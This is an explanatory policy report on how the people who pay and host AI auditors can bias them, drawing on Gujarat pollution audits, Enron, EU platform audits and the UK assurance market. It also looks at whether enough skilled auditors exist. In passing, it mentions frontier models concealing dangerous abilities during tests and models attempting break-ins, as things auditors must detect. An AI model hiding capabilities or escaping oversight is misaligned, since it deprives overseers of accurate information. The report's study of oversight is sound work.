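Being paid by the company it audits gives an auditor reasons to misreport, though plenty of auditors still tell the truth. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In 29 per cent of audits, the auditors reported readings within the legal limit when the true level was above it. When researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, these false reports fell by about 80 per cent.

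AI companies have influence over the people who examine them. Large frontier developers will choose and pay their own auditors when Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028. METR and Transluce take no fee for their work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they can't do it unless those companies let them in.

### How a truthful audit can mislead

An audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor, helps set the scope, controls access to the evidence, and can redact the published report. It can use any of these powers to get a more favorable report without anyone lying.

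Suppose the safety evidence for Tern's underlying model is so weak that four out of five competent auditors would report against it. If the developer sounds out five auditors before hiring one, and they form their views independently, there is a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one will be favourable. The developer hires that auditor, who writes an honest, favourable report.

The fee influences the auditor's judgment more gradually. Illinois prohibits payments that depend on the audit's results, but a developer that gets a bad report can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor who wants to keep the client may call a skipped test a minor deviation when another auditor would have called it material, and both descriptions may be defensible.

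The developer could also exclude an unreleased model from the audit, so that the auditor truthfully reports no serious problems with the public one. It could hand over a year's logs ten days before the deadline, and the auditor would find no evidence of a violation partly because it had too little time to look. If the developer redacts the test results but leaves the conclusion, readers can't judge whether the evidence supports it.

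*Assessing AI* (2025), a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), calls for outsiders to test companies' claims "without constraint on the scope of inquiry or characterization of their findings". Few paid audits would meet that standard. An auditor that is free to report bad news may still prefer not to, so independence also depends on how the auditor is chosen and paid.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

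Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement for audits (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the existing system, auditors visited a factory for about a day in each of three seasons and sent their readings to the factory and the regulator.

The rules already required audit teams to be recertified every two years and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

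The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, selected at random, got a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings in unannounced "backchecks", typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
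- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The engineers also took readings at some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two systems. Many of the false readings under the old system were just below the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit, but 59 per cent actually did, according to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues.

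Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell from 29 per cent to roughly 6 per cent. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. Those factories faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully about the factories assigned to them than about the ones that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

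Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They did find non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Without backchecks, a factory could pay its assigned auditor on the side, and without an adequate fee, the auditor couldn't afford to take the readings.

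**What carries over to AI.** Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. But AI auditors have much the same incentive to please their clients, and a second team could check some AI audits as the engineers checked the factories. The team could send Tern's chatbot a sample of the auditor's refund questions, or recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios, and see whether the results match the auditor's.

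An auditor's opinion that a frontier model is unlikely to work against its developer is much harder to check. Two careful teams could disagree about it for good reasons. Paying auditors according to how closely they matched a second opinion might only teach them to agree with one another.

Another difficulty is that there are few frontier developers, so each auditor would have few audits to backcheck. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings and each had a 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, there was an 89 per cent chance that engineers would repeat at least one. If a regulator backchecked 20 per cent of frontier audits, an auditor with one client would have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a backcheck. The regulator would have to check nearly every audit to deter leniency as strongly.

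The engineers in Gujarat could measure emissions directly, but a second team at an AI company would need access to models, logs and staff that the company controls. The factories' lower emissions also depended on penalties. In Illinois, an unfavourable audit report is not itself a violation, so more truthful audits might affect developers' behaviour less than they affected the behaviour of the factories.

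### Accountants after Enron

AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than companies' financial statements, according to Brundage and colleagues. A failure of auditor independence did much to shape the US rules for auditing those statements.

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron and also advised it. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's building. When a member of Andersen's standards group objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the matter.

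In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and it went bankrupt a month later. In 2002 a jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit and made the partner in charge of an audit step aside after five years. It moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The PCAOB's money comes mainly from a levy on public companies, so the auditors it inspects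 can't cut its budget.

Public companies still pay their own auditors, and the PCAOB still finds poor work. In 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB deliberately inspects riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Missing evidence also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But investors at least know which firms have the problem, whereas nobody publishes a comparable figure for AI audits.

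Research on credit ratings also suggests that rules on conduct don't stop fees from influencing ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### The first audits of large online platforms

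The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer comparison, because its auditors examine how technology companies assess risks from their own products. Nineteen very large platforms and search engines published their first audit reports in late 2024. They chose and paid their auditors. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits.

The auditors did find fault with their clients. By KPMG's count, they gave 18 of the 19 services an adverse or qualified overall opinion. A European Commission official told MLex, a regulatory news service, that auditors had done the work "diligently" and that the first round was largely a success. The official also said many companies were already correcting their own problems.

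However, a platform can get a negative overall opinion for failing a single obligation, and auditors were much more lenient on the broadest ones. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce risks to matters such as public health and fundamental rights. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that X was the only one of the 19 services to receive a negative opinion on these duties. Most auditors checked whether the platform had a documented process but seldom whether it had found the right risks. Frontier developers have similar duties, so an auditor in Illinois could easily take the same approach.

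*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) attributes part of the problem to the audit criteria. In its contract with Meta, EY agreed not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Its audit of Facebook relied on Meta's own definitions of vague words in the law. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta's threshold began at seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. EY could check whether Facebook applied that rule, but it did not say whether the rule was strict enough.

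Holznagel also found little sign of ambitious testing. EY said it inspected "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms reports of illegal content. In its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of the platform's algorithms. The risks that most concern the public, such as recommendations that spread disinformation, depend heavily on those algorithms.

Auditors also withheld opinions on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook. The auditors argued that the Commission might have important evidence they hadn't seen, but Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows them to skip these provisions. Albert thinks the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

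**X changes its auditor.** FTI Consulting audited X and gave opinions even on the obligations under investigation. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the risks from its recommendations, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of one set of risks but couldn't produce it for FTI. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these obligations, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI.

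For the next audit, X hired BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. X may have had other reasons for the change, and the DSA doesn't require a company to keep its auditor. But only two of the 19 services changed auditors, and other audit firms could see that the one auditor to fail a client on its risk duties had lost that client within a year.

Across all the platforms, the share of positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 per cent in the second year, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent, according to KPMG (2026). The platforms may have complied better, or the auditors may have become more lenient. The engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' checks, but nobody did that here, so the percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

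### Capture and redaction inside AI companies

Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company accept embedded evaluators. Critics replied that such evaluators would come to see things the company's way. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends.

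Andersen had offices inside Enron, which is an uncomfortable precedent for auditors who work closely with a company's staff, although Andersen also had $52 million a year in fees to protect. The Gujarat experiment provides little evidence on whether friendship biases auditors, because its auditors spent about three days a year at each factory. By contrast, METR's recent study of AI research at Anthropic took eleven weeks and occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

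Evaluators kept outside the company, however, would not see its internal models and monitoring, which Charnock and colleagues consider central to the risk. METR has also shown that it will criticise its host, although nobody knows whether a team with fewer ties would have been harsher.

AI evaluators also lack a protection that applies to bank examiners, with whom Anthropic compares them. For a year after leaving government, senior bank examiners in the United States may not work for a bank they have examined. AEF-1, the standard on evaluators' working conditions, asks only whether staff work for the AI company at the time of the evaluation, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). METR could therefore answer "No" even though one member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the eleven-week study.

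Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact an evaluator's report has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei says Anthropic may remove information that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but may not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

METR's experience partly supports both sides. Its criticism of Anthropic appeared in public, as Amodei had promised. But Anthropic extensively redacted METR's study, saying that the evidence could help other developers. That reason could justify withholding almost any technical evidence, since nearly everything about how a leading company trains its models could help a competitor. Readers can't tell whether a redaction that protects a trade secret also spares the company embarrassment.

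In September more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for redaction to be limited in time and allowed only to protect certain interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property. A time limit would stop companies from delaying a report indefinitely, but protecting intellectual property is close to the reason that Anthropic gave. A more useful safeguard would be to let someone employed by neither side read the removed passages and check whether the reasons for removing them were genuine.

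In the White House Accord, companies promise to use outside auditors or evaluators, but Avani Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise by hiring either a demanding auditor or the firm that designed its controls. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on qualifications, but she is right about the accord. The companies' promise means little until somebody settles these questions.

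### What the remedies would change

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people and miss the most consequential risks. CDT cites New York City's audit requirement for hiring tools as too narrow to change much. Any remedy for conflicts of interest should therefore affect what auditors examine and report, as well as how independent they look.

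| Remedy | What it changes | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers learn about conflicts | The choice of auditor, fee, scope, access and redactions |
| Ban on auditing one's own advice | The auditor has no consulting income from the client to protect | The audit fee and the choice of auditor |
| Rotation | The company must change auditors after a set period | The choice of the next auditor |
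| Assignment by a regulator | The company can't pick a lenient auditor | Access and redactions, unless the law limits them |
| Pooled fees | No single company can cut off the auditor's income | Access and redactions |
| Auditor liability | Careless work can cost the auditor money | The choice of auditor, fee, scope, access and redactions |
| Registration and peer review | The company must use a recognised auditor | The choice among recognised auditors |

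**Disclosure** takes little effort, and the other remedies are hard to enforce without it. But readers who learn that an evaluator was discussing a job with the company don't know how much less to trust the report. AEF-1's questions also leave gaps. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's report covering OpenAI and other companies, and the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't show this. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months, as Bak-Coleman notes.

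Competitors can also have an interest in the result. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses models for OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. None of Bak-Coleman's examples shows that a conflict changed a finding. Still, evaluators could borrow a rule from American heart specialists, whose guideline panels let members with relevant ties join the discussion but not vote. An individual evaluator with a pending job offer could explain the technical evidence and leave the conclusion to colleagues.

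**A ban on auditing one's own advice** would address the conflict in Desai's example, where a firm would have to criticise its own design. The AI Evaluator Forum goes further in its letter, saying embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, would probably fail that test, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. A strict ban would exclude some of the biggest consulting and accounting firms, which sell far more advice on AI than audits of it.

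Factories in Gujarat had to change auditors after three years, but this did not prevent false reports, because the next auditor also wanted to be hired and so had the same reason to be lenient. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of audit firms after Enron, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. At a frontier AI developer, a new audit firm would also have to spend months learning systems that the previous one already understood. Keeping the firm but changing its lead auditors every few years would preserve more of that knowledge and still break up friendships between auditors and the developer's staff.

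**Assignment by a regulator** would stop companies from shopping for a favourable opinion. In the earlier example, a developer with weak evidence had a 67 per cent chance of finding a sympathetic auditor among five, and random assignment would cut its chance of getting one to 20 per cent. The regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, exclude any with a conflict, and draw one at random. A developer could object to a particular auditor but would have to give a reason. The method depends on the regulator resisting political pressure and having enough qualified auditors to draw from.

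Paying auditors from a pooled fund would free them from the threat of losing next year's contract. An article in Tech Policy Press describes assessors as mostly small and at risk of depending on the AI companies they evaluate, and proposes funding their work independently. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord each paid $1 million a year, roughly the minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a reasonably deep audit, the fund would have $6 million a year, a small sum for companies of their size. The companies shouldn't run the fund, because they could then weaken every auditor at once by cutting the budget.

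An evaluator funded by donations also doesn't depend on fees from the company it evaluates, but donors have interests too. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 for not requiring evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Paying auditors in advance is another partial remedy. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required upfront payment, so their fees no longer depended on giving a rating the client liked. An auditor paid in advance can finish an unwelcome report without losing its fee, but the client can still decline to hire it again the next year.

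**Auditor liability** gives auditors a reason to do the work properly, but Illinois's law has no penalty for careless auditors. The DSA audits show that auditors may give no opinion on the hardest questions if they fear a court will punish any opinion a regulator later contradicts. A law could make auditors liable for work they failed to do, such as tests they reported but never ran, and protect honest judgements that turn out to be mistaken. It would also need to limit when auditors may withhold a conclusion.

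**Registration and peer review** can keep out incompetent auditors and let regulators remove dishonest ones. California's register will do some of this from 2029. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence that evaluators need. But registered auditors still compete for clients, and peer reviewers may go easy on colleagues who will later review them. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, its auditor Andersen announced that Deloitte had reviewed Andersen's quality controls and found them satisfactory.

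A backcheck would test an auditor more rigorously than a peer review of its procedures. Soon after an audit, a second team picked by the regulator would repeat a random sample of the tests and reread some of the logs. The team would need the unredacted report and the same access as the auditor. Illinois's law does not provide for such a team, and the state will routinely receive only the redacted report, so its officials may struggle to tell a lenient audit from a thorough one.

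## How big is the AI audit industry, and are there enough auditors?

The best national figures on the AI audit industry come from Britain, where the government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, with about 12,600 employees. That total includes consultants, software makers and AI developers, so it doesn't show how many people could audit a frontier developer. Few people are needed for that work. If each of the six companies in the White House Accord took six full-time outside assessors, as Anthropic has done with METR, they would need 36 in total. But it could be hard to find 36 qualified people without conflicts of interest.

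### What Britain counted

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sorts the 524 firms into four groups.

| Type of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other services | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
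| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

The largest group of suppliers develops AI, so much of the work may be first-party. These developers and the specialised companies together employ 96 per cent of the workforce. Many suppliers sell advice, training or software rather than audits. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged in its 2025 roadmap that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. Its figures also exclude nonprofits and universities, so a British equivalent of METR would not be counted.

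DSIT estimated that the 524 firms produced £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what they sold minus the cost of the goods and services they bought to produce it. The specialised companies accounted for £0.36 billion of that.

The number of specialised companies identified rose from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84 in 2024, but the earlier study covered the whole AI sector, and a search specifically for assurance companies would probably find more of them. Trade bodies were still quoting the 2024 totals in September 2026, so the official figures don't show how much the industry has grown since.

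Cyber security is a useful comparison because it is an older industry that also sells confidence in computer systems. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) counts 2,603 firms and 69,600 full-time jobs in the industry, about five times as many of each as in AI assurance two years earlier.

Some companies that could use AI assurance don't know which services are available. In a survey of 1,347 British business leaders for DSIT's 2024 study, 94 per cent were familiar with compliance audits, but only 62 per cent with bias audits and 35 per cent with red-teaming. Audit firms may hesitate to train specialists for services that few customers recognise, and customers may then struggle to find one when a law or contract requires it.

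### Why the forecasts disagree

In November 2024 DSIT estimated that the British market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later its roadmap used the same baseline of £1.01 billion but put the potential at £18.8 billion.

The difference comes from the assumptions. For the lower figure, DSIT assumed that the market would keep growing about as fast as it had over the previous five years. For the higher one, it assumed that Britain would remove the barriers to widespread AI adoption. The annual growth rate that each forecast implies over the 11 years from 2024 is:

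- (6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1, or about **18.5 per cent**
- (18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1, or about **30.5 per cent**

A difference of 12 percentage points in assumed annual growth nearly triples the forecast for 2035. Few industries this young have grown at a steady rate for 11 years, and one new law could change demand more than either growth rate allows for.

Commercial forecasts are even harder to compare, because the companies that sell them define the market differently. NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) quotes an estimate by the research firm Mordor Intelligence that the worldwide market for "AI governance" is worth $440 million in 2026 and will reach $1.51 billion by 2031. DSIT's figure for Britain alone in 2024 was about $1.3 billion, roughly three times Mordor's worldwide figure for 2026. DSIT's figure measures value added, which is normally lower than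 sales, so the gap would be wider if both figures measured sales.

Both estimates could be right if one covers mainly governance software and the other includes consulting and developers' own services. Neither measures the demand for third-party audits. NovelVista sells a course for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, so it has a reason to promote forecasts of rapid growth. A company deciding whether to train auditors would learn more from the number of certificates issued and laws with fixed dates.

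### Certificates and the firms that issue them

About 350 organisations held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for their management of AI by mid-2026, according to industry estimates that NovelVista cites. ISO keeps no official count. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which summarises ISO's annual survey, does not list ISO/IEC 42001. It shows 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the older information security standard, which is more than 270 times the estimate for AI.

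The number of certifiers is growing. At least six have announced accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, five of them from ANAB, an American accreditation body. DQS (2026) announced its ANAB accreditation in February and ControlCase (2026) in August. BSI and Perry Johnson Registrars have also gained ANAB accreditation. In September, ANAB's list of applicants for the AI standard still included ControlCase, along with three more certifiers.

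Several of the new certifiers come from accounting. Sensiba, an American accounting firm, holds an ANAB accreditation, and O'Bannon (2026) reported in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* that the accounting firm Aprio gained one in July. A subsidiary of CBIZ, a large accounting and advisory group, has applied for accreditation. Accountants are also entering the AIUC-1 market, where authorised auditors include Schellman and BSI.

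Certifiers probably have enough auditors for current demand. If each certificate takes an average of six days of audit work a year, and each auditor can work 180 audit days a year, 350 certificates would occupy about 12 full-time auditors. If AI certificates became as common as information security ones, certifiers would need more than 3,200 full-time auditors. The actual number of days will vary with the size of the client. Certifiers could train auditors gradually as customers arrive, and many could come from information security audits.

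None of this shows that a certifier could audit a frontier developer. Checking whether a company has put someone in charge of AI risks takes different skills from checking whether a model concealed a dangerous ability during a test.

### What an audit team has to know

The developer of the model behind Tern's refund chatbot promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 on a biological weapons test. Its latest model scored 58. An audit team would need several kinds of expertise to decide whether the developer kept its promise and whether the score is meaningful.

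| Question | Expertise | Where people usually learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Could better prompts or extra training have raised the score? | Machine learning | AI labs, universities and evaluators such as METR |
| Could an amateur follow the model's advice? | Biology | Laboratories and biosecurity groups |
| How many runs would distinguish 58 from 61? | Statistics | Universities and the research departments of many companies |
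| Could a thief copy the model and remove its safeguards? | Computer security | Security firms and government agencies |
| Does the promise cover a model used only inside the company? | Law | Law firms and regulators |
| Are the test records complete and genuine? | Audit practice | Accounting and certification firms |

One person may cover two of these subjects but could hardly cover all six. The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team must have every role the development team has, because auditors can't check the work of a role missing from their own team.

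Chiodo's rule makes sense for technical judgements, because an auditor who has never trained a large model may not think to ask whether staff ran the weapons test before or after the last round of training. But it is too strict to apply to every audit. Financial auditors examine banks without employing a counterpart for each type of trader, and bring in specialists for the riskiest parts. A compliance auditor could do the same, as long as somebody on the team can recognise which parts need a specialist.

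Machine learning expertise is probably the hardest to hire, because audit firms and evaluators compete for it with the companies they examine. Frontier labs can offer high salaries and shares that may become very valuable. A nonprofit has no shares to offer, and an auditor who accepted shares in a client would have a conflict of interest. Some researchers will take less money for independent work, but an industry that depends on them will find it hard to expand quickly.

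### What the new credentials test

Professional bodies and training companies have started to certify individual AI auditors. ISACA, an international association for people who audit and secure computer systems, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit credential in 2025. Candidates must hold a recognised audit qualification, such as ISACA's CISA. The exam covers AI governance and risk, how organisations develop and run AI systems, and the tools and techniques for auditing them.

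An experienced auditor of bank software could use this credential to show that they know which records an AI project should produce and where bias or security problems tend to arise. The credential is much weaker evidence that they could uncover an ability that a frontier model had hidden.

Other credentials cover ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. TRECCERT, which certifies individuals, says it is the first organisation in the world with ANAB accreditation for personal certificates in the standard. The accreditation means that an outside body has examined how TRECCERT runs its exams, but certificate holders may never have audited an AI company.

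A practical exam would provide better evidence of skill. Examiners could give each candidate a small AI system with ten planted faults, such as a missing test log, a grader that overlooks errors and a safeguard switched off for one group of users, and count how many the candidate finds. It would cost more to run than a written exam, and examiners would have to change the faults often because past candidates would describe them to future ones.

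### Does the Illinois law call for a profession that does not exist?

Three weeks after Illinois enacted its audit requirement for frontier developers, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argued in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". The law requires auditors to be competent and to follow auditing standards, but there is no licence for this work and no board to discipline those who do it badly. Accounting firms can audit a company against written rules but have not yet combined that work with knowledge of frontier models. Evaluators have that knowledge, but they test models rather than attest to compliance.

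Co-founders of AIQA Global, an AI assurance company, wrote the column, and they would benefit if the state created the institutions they want. Their description of the gap is still accurate, and opponents of the law make a similar point. Before the law passed, NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected that companies can't hire auditors "to perform audits that have no defined methodology".

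NetChoice's objection is stronger for judgements about safety than for checks of compliance. General assurance standards already cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and word a conclusion. Malackowski and Malackowski think the difficulty for accounting firms is method, and expect the firms to hire the technical people they lack. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) says that the international standard ISAE 3000 can apply to AI, but leaves open how much extra guidance auditors need. The criteria for an Illinois audit come mostly from the developer's own framework, so an auditor can check whether the developer ran a promised pre-release test without needing a theory of what makes a model safe.

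*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the required audit "relatively modest" for this reason. It identifies vague frameworks as an obstacle and quotes a developer as saying it "may also solicit external expert input". The developer would keep that promise whether it consulted 20 experts or none, so even the best auditor could not find a violation. The supply of competent auditors will therefore matter less if developers write promises too vague to break.

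Malackowski and Malackowski also suggest that many evaluators would be ineligible because they have research relationships with the developers. The law prohibits a financial interest rather than every relationship, so a nonprofit that has worked with a developer without payment may still qualify, although free computing power from that developer could lead to a dispute.

Historical examples give some reason for patience. An insurance investigator opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894, when faulty electrical equipment was causing fires, and a profession of product testers grew up around such work. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 gave auditors a central role in the stock market. But New York had licensed public accountants since 1896, so Congress could rely on a profession already decades old, while Illinois has no equivalent for frontier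 AI.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the delay until January 2028 gives developers time to build compliance programmes. Auditors can use the same period, almost 13 months from early December 2026, to hire specialists, agree on a method and carry out a trial audit. It is too short to train a newcomer in both machine learning and auditing. The first Illinois audits will therefore probably come from partnerships between existing firms and evaluators, with no professional body to check their quality.

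### How many people would frontier audits take?

The number of auditors needed depends mostly on how deeply each team looks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a reasonably thorough audit, their second level of assurance, costs at least $1 million. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year, including salary, equipment and overheads, $1 million pays for two people for a year. METR placed six people at Anthropic. A team that followed Chiodo's rule might need about 15, depending on how finely the company divides its roles.

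At any time, some qualified people can't audit a particular company because they own its shares, recently worked there or are discussing a job with it, and others are on leave or in training. If one in four is unavailable, the industry needs a third more people than the number at work.

| Depth of the audit | People per company | At work in six companies | Needed if one in four is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
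| One $1 million audit a year | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| A team the size of METR's at Anthropic | 6 | **36** | 48 |
| A counterpart for each development role | 15 | 90 | 120 |

Existing evaluators provide only some of the 36 full-time places. METR's six people at Anthropic have continuing access, but Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for only four months, which is equivalent to two people for a year. Together, the two teams provide eight places. METR's work at OpenAI, Transluce's six-week pilot and Goodfire's research each add only a little more.

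Hiring is a bigger obstacle than money for METR, the largest evaluator. METR reported about $71 million in commitments over six months. Employing 36 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $18 million a year, so the commitments could cover them for almost four years if METR spent the money on nothing else. But METR would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

Even the largest estimate in the table, 120 people, is under 1 per cent of the workforce that DSIT counted in Britain. Frontier auditing could therefore remain short of people while the wider industry grows quickly. A large accounting firm could supply dozens of staff to check records, but they would not help if the team lacked the two or three people able to judge the tests.

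The estimate covers only the companies that signed the accord. Each additional developer would need another team, and a company that releases models in quick succession might need a larger one.

### Britain's plan to build a profession

Britain has the most developed government plan for increasing the supply of AI auditors, a roadmap from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Two months before DSIT published it, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, the providers and experts whom DSIT consulted were worried about quality, a shortage of skills, access to information and the speed of technical change.

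The roadmap considered three ways to show customers that an auditor is competent.

| Model | What somebody would check | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's knowledge, skills and experience | Clear careers for auditors and more confidence for clients | Too few courses, and AI changes faster than qualifications |
| Process certification | One method, such as a bias audit or a performance test | More consistent work, fairly soon | Cost to small firms, and few settled methods to certify |
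| Accreditation | Whether a whole firm is competent and impartial | A recognised mark of quality from UKAS, the national accreditation body | Few technical standards, with limited scope |

DSIT planned to start with the auditors themselves, through a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills they need. It thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body. *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, an analysis by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes process certification and accreditation as longer-term goals. Certifying a method requires agreement on the right method, and accrediting a firm requires standards to assess it against, but a skills framework can begin with general abilities such as planning a test or questioning a client's evidence.

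This order is sensible while methods are still changing, because a professional body's skills framework is easier to revise than an international standard. But a voluntary code gives customers little protection, since a careless auditor can choose not to sign it.

The UK government announced an AI assurance consortium in June 2026, nine months after its roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the group, and its *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the members. In its first year, the consortium is to produce a code of ethics, a registration process, a skills framework, and requirements for the information that auditors should receive. techUK, the trade association that runs the consortium's industry group, says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that it expects any later certification scheme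 to begin with AI auditing, which it considers the most mature part of the market.

By September, work on all three was under way, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). If the consortium keeps to its timetable, it will finish around mid-2027.

The work on information may help auditors as much as the code does. The roadmap lists what an auditor may have to see, including the limits of a system's intended use, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its settings, and records of who approved changes. If a hospital hires an auditor to examine a diagnostic program, but the maker won't disclose which hospitals supplied the training data, the auditor can't tell whether the program was tested on the same patients it was trained on. With a published list of what auditors normally need, the hospital could require access to that information in its purchase contract.

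**Money for new methods.** The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The fund will support research, prototypes and pilots, with a focus on highly capable systems, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). In January 2026 the government announced £10.5 million of public money for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute (Horton, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). DSIT awarded the contract directly to the laboratory, for an estimated four years from April 2026.

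NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the fund. If the centre's £10.5 million comes out of the fund's £11 million, only £500,000 would be left for other applicants. DSIT planned to open the first round of applications in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

The centre's main job, according to the contract notice (Find a Tender, 2026), is to help companies create and check new tests for AI systems. Without tests of known reliability, each audit depends on the judgement of a scarce expert. Better tests could relieve the shortage of auditors in a way that training can't, because once researchers establish how reliable a test is, an auditor of ordinary skill can use it and explain the result.

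### AI agents as audit staff

Auditors already use AI agents because a frontier company produces more records than people can read. In Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts. At one minute each, a person working 1,800 hours a year would have needed about 85 years to read them.

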